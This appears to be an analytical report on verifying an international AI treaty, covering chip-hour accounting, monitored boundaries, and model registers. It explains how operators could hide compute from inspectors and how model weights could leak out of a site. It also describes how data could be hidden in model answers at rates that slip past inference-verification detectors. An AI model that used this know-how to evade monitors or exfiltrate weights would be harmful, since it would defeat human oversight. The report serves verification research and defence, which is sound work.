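Cloud companies already record the chip-hours that each customer uses, for billing and other purposes, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Inspectors could start with these records, but the records come from the party under inspection. To check the record of a training run, inspectors can repeat part of the run. The developer keeps the checkpoints, data, code and random settings of each run. An inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

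Suppose a 90-day run has a checkpoint every six hours, which divides it into 360 segments, and the developer skipped the computation for a tenth of them. Inspectors would have to re-run 23 segments for a 90 per cent chance of picking one that was skipped. That would take 138 hours on as many chips as the original run used. If the developer saved a checkpoint every six minutes, inspectors would still need to re-run about 23 segments, but this would take only 2.3 hours on the original number of chips, or about ten days on a hundredth as many. The developer would then have to store 21,600 checkpoints.

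A matching segment shows that the declared program leads from one checkpoint to the next, but the developer may have produced the record with less computing than declared. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including joining records from different runs and submitting code that copies finished weights from a file disguised as training data. The chips would then be free for other work during the declared hours. Inspectors could require random starting weights and a random order of training data, and could test whether each checkpoint has partly memorised its most recent training data, as genuine ones do. Researchers have run only a few experiments on these defences. Randomising the order also doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, because the data doesn't exist in advance.

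An operator can also do the declared work but exaggerate how much computing it took. It could, for example, declare the same job twice or add code for calculations that the chips never perform. This has the same effect as overstating waste at a plutonium plant. Of the ways to inflate a declaration, Baker and colleagues consider adding unused code the hardest to detect.

One way a developer could exaggerate the computing used in a training run is to claim recalculation that never happened. Chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer claims a run of 10²⁵ operations, for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of recalculation. If inspectors accepted the extra 5 × 10²⁴ operations without checking, a developer who had avoided the recalculation would have that many to spare, more than enough to train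 DeepSeek-R1.

For inference, inspectors would re-run a random sample of users' prompts and compare the answers with the originals. Even if the operator is honest, the answers can differ slightly because of rounding or because chips process requests in different groupings. Baker and colleagues list six sources of such variation and expect that engineers can remove each one. The operator would also have to keep customers' prompts, perhaps for only a few days. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add about 0.01 per cent to costs, so the main objection is privacy.

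### How many chip-hours the work needed

Re-running confirms that the declared work took place, but inspectors also need to know how much chip time it required. In the simplest method that Baker and colleagues propose, they assume the developer worked efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work and the equipment. Developers commonly reach about 50 per cent in training.

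A declared run of 10²⁵ operations on H100 chips needs 7.0 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation and 5.6 million at 50 per cent. If inspectors assume 40 per cent but the developer secretly achieves 50, 1.4 million spare chip-hours will be recorded as verified use. Those are enough for a hidden run of 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which the draft AI agreement would ban. If inspectors assume 50 per cent to be safe, an honest developer that achieves 40 has 1.4 million chip-hours it can't explain. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors choose a high but achievable figure and help honest developers reach it, possibly with financial compensation.

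Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from electricity use, by multiplying the energy each chip uses by the number of operations it performs per unit of energy. But a chip's energy efficiency depends on the type of calculation, its temperature and its clock speed, so the same meter reading can fit different amounts of work. Suppose a reading on one server could come from either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and the same reading on another server could come from either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could declare 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but run 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. Each server's reading would match the declaration, although half the computing would be missing from it. Inspectors could reject declarations that assign jobs to servers this inefficiently, but they would first need to know how much of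 each job each server could do.

The remaining method compares a chip's power use and data traffic over time with the pattern the declared work normally produces. Inspectors could use cruder signals to classify work as training or inference, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion.

Better instruments would help with all of these methods. Devices on the network cables could record samples of the data that servers exchange, including the code they receive. They couldn't record all of it, because at 100 gigabytes a second a device would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. Baker and colleagues say that proving from these samples that a cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem. Power sensors are simpler, but because of small measurement errors, each chip would probably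 need its own, which would mean millions of sensors worldwide.

A counter inside the chip would make much of this inference from outside unnecessary. H100s already count their own operations, but the firmware that does this was designed for debugging, and a state could interfere with it. According to an estimate quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

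### A place to check the secrets

AI inspectors can't take a checkpoint away for analysis, as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium samples, because the checkpoint is the whole model. They also can't rely on the developer to re-run its own work, because it could fake the result.

Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster of chips in a building that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply the computers and protect them from tampering. The developer's side would control everything that left the building, block radio signals and search staff for storage devices. Checkpoints, code and data would go in, and ideally only a yes or no on compliance would come out.

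Inspectors can re-run work most exactly on the type of chip the developer used, but a chip designed by the developer's own country could contain a hidden function that makes false work look genuine. Inspectors could ask for a version of the program that runs on their own hardware and compare the results, but they would have to allow for larger differences. The building would also hold copies of models that the developer wants to protect, giving thieves another place to steal them from.

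Scher and Thiergart say mutually trusted computing would be very difficult to achieve, and estimate that partial re-running is one to five years from being ready. They suggest that greater access could substitute for some of the missing technology. For example, inspectors could read the code on the chips if a government were willing to reveal some of its most sensitive secrets to foreigners.

### What a 1 per cent remainder allows

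Suppose all this works, and inspectors at a 100,000-chip site can account for all but 1 per cent of its capacity. This is probably optimistic, because Meta's own engineers saw throughput vary by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day when they trained Llama 3.

The remainder is 8.76 million chip-hours a year, the same as 1,000 chips working all the time. The table shows what an operator could do with it, assuming H100 chips that train at 40 per cent of peak speed:

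| Activity | Share of the site's yearly capacity | Time needed on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 40% | 40 years |
| Training DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) | 0.32% | 117 days |
| Training run of 10²⁴ operations | 0.08% | 29 days |
| The imagined attack on electricity companies | 0.026% | 10 days |
| Running one copy of a 1-terabyte model all year | 0.013% | Starts at once on 13 chips |

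For a treaty aimed at the largest training runs, a 1 per cent remainder is a good result. Scher and Thiergart say that verification should aim to make a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long, and an operator limited to 1 per cent of its chips would come close to that. The operator would also have to hide the remainder in every balance, giving inspectors many chances to notice. A treaty that banned runs above 10²⁴ operations would need much tighter accounts, because an operator could use the remainder to complete such a run within a month.

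Leaving the same remainder unexplained gives almost no protection against a copied model. One thousand chips can hold 76 copies of a 1-terabyte model, all running at once from the first day. Cutting the remainder to 0.1 per cent would still leave room for seven copies. To rule out a single copy, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.01 per cent of the site's capacity, less than a hundredth of the ordinary variation that Meta observed.

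More frequent balances would make short bursts of activity easier to find. The electricity attack, which uses 320 chips for 30 days, takes up 0.026 per cent of a year's capacity but 0.32 per cent of a month's, which is still less than 1 per cent. The operator could also spread the hidden work over the whole site, using each chip for a few minutes a day. This suits inference better than training, because inference divides easily into short, separate jobs, while training needs many chips to work in step.

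Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to activities that use thousands of chips for months. They say that the power use of small deployments could fall within the error of power sensors, and that only network taps or security features in the chips might reveal these deployments.

### Chips that nobody has located

A balance for one site is of little use if the operator has another site that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose whichever check is least likely to catch it, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. A state planning a violation would therefore respond to good accounting at its declared sites by moving the work to undeclared chips.

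There are only rough estimates of how many such chips there could be. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which estimates the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only 15 per cent of the stock, about 3 million chips, partly because it looked only for large sites that public sources could confirm. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown holders. Koopmanschap and Barten think more research could trace most of these, so they estimate that roughly a million chips are unaccounted for.

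If inspectors could explain all but 1 per cent of the computing time at every site that held the 15.7 million traced chips, the unexplained time would equal the work of 157,000 chips. The million untraced chips are more than six times as many. Even if most of them do ordinary work for small companies, finding more of them would probably reduce the room for violations more than better meters at known sites would.

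Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping known chips within the rules, keeping new chips from escaping control and finding the chips that are already hidden. They argue that finding hidden chips will fail first as a treaty's limits are lowered, because smaller facilities are harder to find. Inspectors at a known site can watch each chip however low the limit is, and in the worst case cut the power. New chips are also fairly easy to follow, because one company makes nearly all the advanced ones and only three make the fast memory they need.

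Smaller data centres are harder to find because their equipment is less distinctive. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of cooler found on hospitals and hotels. One program that searches satellite images found every test site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. There are also more small sites to search. Somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, while between 10,000 and 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts.

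Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single open study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a state that deliberately concealed a building might hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's argument about the order of failure doesn't depend on the exact number, and it seems sound because a smaller facility employs fewer people, uses less power and leaves fewer records.

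If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory onward, the stock of hidden chips could not grow, and inspectors would have to search for it only once, when the treaty began. Old chips would gradually become less useful for training at the frontier, but they could run a copied model for as long as they worked.

### Objections and replies

Better algorithms make the balance less protective even if the accounts stay equally accurate. If methods keep improving threefold a year, then after four years an operator could use the 1 per cent remainder to do what would have taken about 10²⁷ operations at the start. To give the same protection, inspectors would have to shrink the remainder from 1 per cent to about 0.012 per cent. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't prevent a given ability from spreading indefinitely. They see its purpose as overseeing the newest models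 while governments prepare defences, and suggest that states could gain more time by limiting chip production and perhaps large experiments with algorithms. This is a reasonable aim for a treaty on new models, but it does little about a dangerous model that has already been copied.

Another objection is that people can use chips the treaty doesn't count. Scher and Thiergart would start with the definition of an AI chip in American export controls, which leaves out most consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and would revise it as technology changed. Excluding these chips is defensible for training as long as slow connections make thousands of scattered cards inefficient, though Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of distributed training could change this. It is much harder to defend for inference. A 1-terabyte model fits in the memory of 42 consumer cards with 24 gigabytes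 each, or 21 if the holder compresses it to half its size. The model would run slowly, but the treaty's accounts would not include the cards. Counting them would mean inspecting gamers and small businesses, which Baker and colleagues want to avoid.

Permitted work can also conceal forbidden work. Re-running a sample of prompts should expose an operator that secretly runs a different model from the one it declared, but not a military customer that uses the declared model's answers to plan an attack or train a smaller model. The chip-hours would still balance, because the operator did exactly the work it declared. Inspectors could examine the prompts and answers in the shared building, as Baker and colleagues suggest for checking whether declared work is allowed. They would need a way to recognise the forbidden purpose, and the customer could disguise it by splitting the task into harmless-looking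 questions. Work unrelated to AI poses a milder version of the problem. An AI company that reported using $1 billion of computing for weather simulations would attract suspicion, but a university might have good reason to run them.

### A stored model uses no chip-hours

Training and running a model use chip-hours, but storing one doesn't, so a state's stored copies would add nothing to the unexplained remainder. Chip accounts can therefore limit the training of large models and, less tightly, the number of copies a state runs, but not the number it possesses. If the state later ran a copy on 13 of the 100,000 chips at a declared site, the next balance would contain an extra 0.013 per cent of unexplained time.

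## Keeping model weights inside a monitored boundary

A stored copy of a model uses no chip time, but it still has to sit on a drive somewhere. If a model exists only in buildings that inspectors know about, they can try to keep it there by monitoring each building's boundary and measuring everything that leaves. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this a promising way to check how states use their models. Strong security would keep the weights inside a data centre, which inspectors would watch closely.

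### Counting what leaves

Inspectors at a monitored facility don't need to know how many copies it holds. Engineers can load, back up and delete the model a thousand times a day without affecting the treaty, provided no copy gets out. Inspectors account for the data that has crossed the boundary without explanation:

L = Σ (bytes sent out − bytes inspectors can explain)

If L is smaller than the smallest usable version of the model, no complete copy can have left through the channels that inspectors measure. Inspectors can then treat the model as conserved, because it can't appear in a new place unless a large amount of data passes a meter. Developers can store weights in far fewer bytes than they use to serve them, so the limit on L needs a wide margin.

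A plutonium plant takes inventory every year and then starts a new balance. L can't be reset this way, because anyone holding data that left last year can add this year's to it. A ten-year treaty therefore has one balance covering all ten years.

In nuclear plants, seals and cameras support the material balance, and inspectors can measure the plutonium again if a camera fails. Inspectors at a model facility have no such check, because copying a model leaves no shortfall to measure. A monitoring system that works 99.99 per cent of the time is off for about 53 minutes a year, long enough to send the 1-terabyte model from the earlier examples over a ten-gigabit link about four times. Two such systems that failed independently would be off together for less than a second a year, but a power cut or a corrupt guard might disable both. The facility could also cut its connections whenever a monitor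 failed, but this would interrupt service to its customers.

### Cables

The simplest control is a slow connection. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else, just enough for a chatbot's answers. A language model produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of about 150,000, each token carries at most about 17 bits of information. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, the rate that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) assume in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 128 chips produce at most about 4.4 megabits a second. At that speed, sending a terabyte of model weights would take about three weeks.

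A site with 200,000 chips, however, could produce enough text in about 20 minutes to carry a terabyte. Many services also send answers one token at a time and wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, which could raise the site's ordinary traffic to 80 gigabytes a second in the worst case. Limits on volume can therefore protect a small site, but at a large one inspectors also have to check what the traffic contains.

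Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash the data passing through and send the inspectors only the hashes. The hashes would not reveal the content, but the inspectors could later ask for the data behind a hash and check that it matched. The operator would send that data to a secure building, like the one Baker and colleagues propose, where computers would re-run the work.

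Random checks are effective here, though they were almost useless for finding one forbidden drive among 100,000, because a terabyte of weights hidden in ordinary answers would have to leave in a great many messages. If a share p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 checks would give inspectors a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there was.

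Neither side would have to trust a processor the other had built. Glass splitters in the fibres would give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends, without letting it alter the original. The gateway would overwrite the parts of each packet that a sender could otherwise choose freely, and would release packets on a fixed schedule. The overwriting would need random numbers, and whoever supplied them could use them to send messages. Each side would therefore commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway would combine the two.

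Cankaya and colleagues have specified the gateway but not built it. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation ran at 39 megabits a second, far below the 100 gigabits a second of a typical link, although other researchers have built devices that rewrite packets at the higher speed. The design does not limit incoming data, which could include instructions for hidden work.

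### Gates

All of this assumes that the weights can leave only through the cables. A one-terabyte drive fits in a shirt pocket and, unlike plutonium, emits no radiation that a detector at the gate could pick up, so guards would have to search people, vehicles and equipment. Technicians would also need to shred broken drives inside the boundary, about 20 a week if 1 per cent of a site's 100,000 drives fail each year.

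*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates data centre inspections as possible with present technology, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A boundary needs guards and instruments at all hours. Cankaya and colleagues treat sealing the building as a separate problem that they don't solve, and mention radio signals, power lines and heat as other channels inspectors would have to consider.

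### Checking answers against a trusted re-run

An operator who controls the servers could try to hide data in the model's answers, and inference verification limits how much. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the same model, prompt and seed should get nearly the same answer, so an answer that differs too much is suspicious.

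*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server re-runs a random sample and scores each token by how likely an honest machine would have been to choose it. Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the server can process the finished text in one pass instead of producing it token by token. If a site sent out 500 million messages a day, 1 per cent of them carried hidden data, and staff wanted to see 1,000 of those before raising an alarm, they would have to re-run only about 0.02 per cent of the messages.

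In the experiments, rounding differences between honest runs left more than one acceptable token about 2 per cent of the time. Hidden data must fit within that variation to escape notice. The operator can convey nothing where the checker would accept only one token, and at most one bit where it would accept two. Adding up these amounts gives an upper limit for any method of hiding data, so Rinberg and colleagues didn't have to guess what an attacker would do.

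The tests covered four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model answered 500 prompts from a public collection of real conversations, writing up to 500 tokens per answer. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, hidden information was limited to less than 0.5 per cent of what the text could otherwise carry. At a site that sends out about a terabyte a day, this limit raises the time needed to leak a 1-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200.

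The paper is inconsistent about its false-alarm rate, giving a figure below 1 per cent in the abstract but 0.01 per cent in the list of results. Cankaya and colleagues use the lower figure. At 1 per cent, an honest 500-token answer would contain five flagged tokens on average, whereas at 0.01 per cent only about one answer in 20 would contain any. The lower figure is also based on at most 250,000 tokens, which would include about 25 false alarms at that rate.

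A theorem in the paper states the limit more generally. Suppose the operator sends ℓ tokens and the checker allows at most τ bits of deviation per token. The chance of getting n secret bits out without being flagged is then at most

(2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2ⁿ

This is negligible unless ℓτ comes close to n. A limit of 0.5 per cent is about 0.1 bits per token, and a terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so leaking a terabyte would take about 80 trillion tokens. A small service might need years to generate that many. Cankaya and colleagues point out that 200,000 chips working at full speed would need less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is serving users and the operator controls every answer, but a percentage limit still protects a large site much less than a small one.

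The same limit looks even weaker for a treaty that halts frontier AI development. Over a ten-year halt, inspectors could tolerate a leak of only about 137 megabytes a day. The site that sends out a terabyte a day could leak 5 gigabytes a day, about 36 times the tolerable rate, and the 200,000-chip site could leak about 3,000 times that rate.

Rinberg and colleagues prove a tighter limit for a system in which the outside recipient doesn't know the seed, each token's random number depends on the tokens before it, and the operator has little time to search for convenient answers. Based on their measurements, the limit is roughly 0.02 bits per token, which would extend the three days to about 12. They caution that the limit relies on a simplified picture of how often the choice of token is open, measured on ordinary prompts.

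Removing the variation altogether would help more. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems already give identical answers when the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. They also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published code that does this for a large model with supposedly little loss of speed. If every answer were reproducible, inspectors could reject any that differed. Some smaller channels would remain. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one could carry about 1,000 bits a day, and at that rate leaking a terabyte would take more than 17 million years.

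### Evidence that builds up over many answers

A patient leaker might change each answer so little that none looked suspicious. An alarm that went off at every small deviation would be useless because it would flag many honest answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports that, in tests of four models, between 41 and 87 per cent of honest answers contained at least one token that differed from the re-run.

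Their test, published in October 2026, therefore accumulates evidence. Inspectors first use honest answers to estimate an upper bound, q, on how often a given kind of deviation occurs in normal operation. The evidence then starts at 1, and after each new answer the software multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains that kind of deviation and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets how much each answer counts. Deviations raise the evidence and clean answers lower it. The software runs seven versions of the test, for deviations that are progressively harder to explain by rounding, and sounds the alarm when their average reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm stays below 1 per cent however long the test runs.

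In simulated streams of 250 answers, the test caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed had a better chance of evading it if they leaked slowly. For Qwen3-32B, a dense model, the test caught every stream leaking 0.026 bits per token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has more natural variation, it caught none, even at 0.030 bits per token. At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about a year and a half from the site that sends out a terabyte a day, but under eight days from the 200,000-chip site.

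The streams were short, and a longer one would give the test more evidence only if the leak pushed deviations above the normal bound. The guarantee also requires the model, software and mix of prompts to stay as they were during calibration. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that inference verification can limit the channel but can't close it, because a server has to send answers to its users. Slow leaks of this kind could also carry a password or an encryption key, which are far smaller than a model.

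### When the owner is the adversary

Rinberg and colleagues consider a thief who has taken over the servers that answer a company's users. The company still controls everything else and wants the checks to work. Under a treaty, inspectors instead have to prevent the company or its government from taking out the company's own model. One of Rinberg's co-authors, Keri Warr, also co-wrote the October paper and works at Anthropic, which has its own weights to protect.

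| What the method relies on | A company guarding against a thief | Inspectors guarding against the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs of all traffic | The company wants no gaps | The owner may benefit from gaps |
| An honest re-run | The company keeps a clean second system | Both sides need a system and a reference copy they trust |
| Calibration on honest answers | The company knows when its system is clean | The owner's machines produce the answers |
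| Searches at the gate | The guards work for the company | Guards on the owner's payroll may look away |
| No copy already outside | The company's own copies are harmless | One earlier copy defeats the purpose |

Inspectors could deal with much of this by supplying their own equipment and staff. Cankaya and colleagues design for the treaty case and compare it to an insider threat, since the aim is to stop an operator from communicating secretly with its own hardware. But if the site's owner wants a copy of the weights, all the employees may be following orders, and the owner also designed the building.

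Better equipment can't help with a copy made before the inspectors arrived, so a monitored boundary provides little assurance about a model its developer has already held for a year. It would be far more useful for a model trained after the inspectors installed their equipment, because the boundary would enclose every checkpoint from the start.

Even a new model may legitimately have to cross the boundary. A company that trains a model at one site and serves it from 20 others has to send the whole file to each of them. The company's own network staff could record an encrypted file in transit, so encryption would keep the model confined only if the company didn't have the key.

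Confinement also does not restrict how a model is used inside the building. A model might spend a month working out how to attack a power grid, and the resulting plan could fit in a few pages. Cankaya and colleagues regard hidden work inside, combined with small messages sent out, as the main remaining risk, and would rely on chip accounting to detect the work.

### Weights that only one chip can use

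Engineers could keep the decryption key from the company by building it into a chip. The chip would decrypt the weights only within its own circuits, so copies of the encrypted file would be unusable on other machines. Inspectors could then track the chips instead of the files.

Several methods can tie model weights to particular hardware. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics chip with confidential computing, a protected mode that can restrict weights to authorised hardware. Another method uses a physically unclonable function, a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences between chips into a fingerprint. In the design described in *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (2023), the chip derives a key from its fingerprint, encrypts the weights with it and regenerates the key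 whenever it runs the model. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) describes a related method that scrambles the weights so that the stored model works only with the right device's fingerprint.

Such chips would have to meet stricter requirements under a treaty than in commercial use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes a sealed monitoring processor for AI chips, distinguishes two levels of protection. Verifying how chips have been used requires only that nobody can tamper with many of them undetected, while protecting secret keys requires an enclosure that disables the chip before an intruder gets in. Its companion overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), adds that all parties could trust the devices only if they were fully open to audit and could withstand tampering by states.

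*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for the lower standard because a state laboratory can open and probe individual chips but can't economically do so to thousands, and inspectors could later find the damage. That reasoning is sound for training limits, since a violator would need thousands of chips, but it fails for confining weights. Extracting the key from one chip could be enough to unlock the weights stored for it, and inspectors would find the broken seal only after the weights had left the boundary. The paper also says that the H100's existing features don't protect against physical attack, and it rates hardware that could satisfy a treaty as still needing research and development.

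The most radical option is to build the weights into the chip. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* reports that Taalas makes chips that each run one model, at about 17,000 tokens a second per user, roughly ten times as fast as a graphics chip. Inspectors could count these chips as they count plutonium canisters. But the manufacturer needs the weights as a file to make the chips, and anyone with access to that file could copy it.

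The other methods have the same weakness. Somebody holds the unencrypted weights before locking them, so a developer who sells locked copies can keep an unlocked one. To prevent this, the training chips would have to encrypt the weights from the first step and never release them, even in checkpoints. Researchers would then have to build and debug a model whose weights they could never read.

### Quantum copy protection

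The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics shows that no process can turn one unknown quantum state into two identical ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed using this to protect software. *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2011) defines the scheme, in which a vendor turns a program that computes a function f into a quantum state. The buyer can use the state to compute f, but can't efficiently prepare more states that also compute it. *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020) notes that such protection is impossible with ordinary computers, because anyone can copy the bits.

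Quantum protection also fails for any function that a user can work out from its inputs and outputs, because the user can write an ordinary program for it and copy that. Aaronson therefore excluded these "learnable" functions. Ananth and La Placa later proved that no single scheme can protect every unlearnable function. Their proof assumes that a standard mathematical problem, learning with errors, is hard for quantum computers, and that a quantum form of computing on encrypted data exists. *A Note on Copy-Protection from Random Oracles* (2022) extends the result to schemes that compute the function only approximately, and rules out a further class of schemes under similar assumptions.

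*New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) proves that any unlearnable function can be copy-protected relative to a classical oracle, an idealised black box that everyone can query but nobody can open. *Unclonable Cryptography with Unbounded Collusions and Impossibility of Hyperefficient Shadow Tomography* (2023) extends this to buyers who pool any number of protected copies. These theorems don't contradict Ananth and La Placa's impossibility proof, because a real vendor would have to replace the black box with actual code. The 2020 paper suggests using code scrambled so that nobody can understand it, and conjectures that the scheme would then be secure for certain functions that the impossibility proof doesn't cover.

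Researchers have more concrete schemes only for very simple functions. *On the Feasibility of Unclonable Encryption, and More* (2022) treats point functions, which output 1 for a single secret input and 0 for everything else, much like a password check. A 2020 paper treats compute-and-compare programs, which check whether the result of a calculation equals a secret value. A frontier language model performs trillions of operations per token, and a quantum computer would have to perform them on the protected state without destroying it. Quantum computers in 2026 are far too small and error-prone for that.

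Language models may also be too learnable to protect, since distillation can already approximate a model from its outputs alone. This doesn't settle whether language models are learnable in the mathematical sense, but an approximation could be good enough for a state that wanted a forbidden ability.

Even a working scheme would not stop the model's owner from copying it. Under the definition in *On the Feasibility of Unclonable Encryption, and More*, the procedure that creates the protected state takes an ordinary description of the function as input, which for a language model is the weight file. The owner could give a customer a copy that physics prevents the customer from duplicating, and would still have the original file.

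## Registers, marks and proofs of deletion

A treaty could let states copy a model as often as they like, provided every model running on a monitored chip matches an entry in a register. Inspectors would then not need to count the copies. The idea comes from arms control, where researchers in the 1980s looked for ways to enforce limits on weapons that satellites couldn't count.

### A ban on untagged weapons

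*Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (Fetter and Garwin, 1989) starts from the INF Treaty's ban on a whole class of missiles. Under such a ban, a single sighting of a banned missile is clear evidence of a violation. A numerical limit is harder to check. An inspector who finds 30 missiles at one base in January, 40 at a second in June and 50 at a third in December can't tell whether the total exceeds the limit, because some missiles may have moved between the bases.

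Fetter and Garwin proposed issuing exactly as many tags as the treaty allowed weapons, and fixing one to an essential part of each weapon, such as a tank's turret. Any weapon without a tag would be evidence of a violation, and inspectors wouldn't need to count the rest. Suppose a state hides 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1 per cent of the area and has a 20 per cent chance of spotting each missile there, so it finds 0.2 missiles on average. Four inspections a year would have about an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one missile within two years, however many tagged missiles the treaty allowed.

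The method depends on tags that nobody can copy. *Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) considers a limit of 20,000 tanks spread over 50 sites, and a state that adds 10 per cent more tanks with duplicate serial numbers. Inspectors who visit two sites a week and read a tenth of the numbers at each have only a 50 per cent chance of seeing the same number twice within a year. If each permitted tank instead has a tag with a pattern that nobody can reproduce, such as flakes of glitter set in epoxy, a single visit to one site gives a 98 per cent chance of finding an illegal tank, because about one tank in eleven has no valid tag and the inspectors check about 40.

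Fetter and Garwin acknowledged that tags could not reveal a hidden stockpile. But tags would keep the hidden weapons out of declared facilities, so the state would need a second, secret system for storing, testing and repairing them. Fetter and Garwin also doubted that inspectors would ever be shown an untagged missile, because a state that had one at a site would find excuses to delay the visit. In practice, the evidence of a violation would more likely be the state's refusal to allow the inspection.

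### Registering a model

The natural tag for a model is the hash of its weight file, but every exact copy has the same hash, so it works more like a painted serial number than a glitter tag. An inspector who reads a registered hash learns that the state may run this model, but not whether this copy exceeds the permitted number. Inspectors can therefore use a register to enforce a ban on unregistered models, but not a limit on the number of copies.

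Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, gives an example of such rules. Developers would give at least one independent body a hash of every checkpoint and of the data used to train it. This hash, handed over in advance, is called a commitment. It reveals almost nothing about the file, but the developer can't later substitute a different one. Developers could deploy only models on an approved list, even inside their own companies, and a model might have to pass a standard set of tests to be listed.

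A single hash of the whole file would be awkward, because a large model is spread over many chips and each holds only a part. The developer can instead divide a 1-terabyte file into a million one-megabyte pieces, hash each piece, and then hash the results in pairs until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To show that one piece belongs to the registered model, the developer supplies the piece and about 20 other hashes (640 bytes). Chips can do much of the hashing in parallel. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which they hash all the pieces of an array at once and a processor then combines the results.

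Some commitments also let a developer prove facts about a model's outputs without showing anyone the weights, but these take more effort to prepare. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports committing to a model with 70 billion weights. The method used eight bytes per weight, or about 560 gigabytes in total, so the first attempt failed on a computer with 503 gigabytes of memory. A revised version computed the commitment in about 60 gigabytes by loading one block of weights at a time.

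A register entry is useful only if it refers to the model that the testers examined. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes how a checker could test an answer against a committed model by checking a few random points in the calculation, but the method assumes that somebody computed the commitment correctly. A developer could submit a harmless model for testing and register the hash of another, so inspectors would have to compute the hash themselves, in the building where they run the tests.

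### Checking what a chip holds

Inspectors then need to find out which model a chip is running. In Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), each chip would save a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments, and inspectors would later compare a sample of these records with what the owner declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a similar log. Both methods depend on the chip recording its memory accurately.

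*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tests a method that doesn't depend on trusted software in the chip. An inspector asks for a hash of randomly chosen parts of the registered model and sets a short deadline. A chip reads its own memory much faster than it can fetch data from elsewhere, so only a chip that already holds those parts should answer in time.

A correct answer shows that the registered model is present, but the chips may have enough memory left for a second, smaller one. Inspectors could have the chips fill the spare memory with random numbers during the check, but the chips would have to stop serving users meanwhile. Cankaya would instead rely mainly on hashed network traffic and random re-runs, as at a monitored boundary, because an answer from a different model would not match the re-run.

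### What 300 random checks can find

If 1 per cent of monitored chips are running an unregistered model, the chance that k random checks all miss it is 0.99ᵏ. With 300 checks this is 4.9 per cent, so inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such chip. That chance is almost the same whether there are 100,000 monitored chips or ten million.

The result depends heavily on how many chips run the model and for how long:

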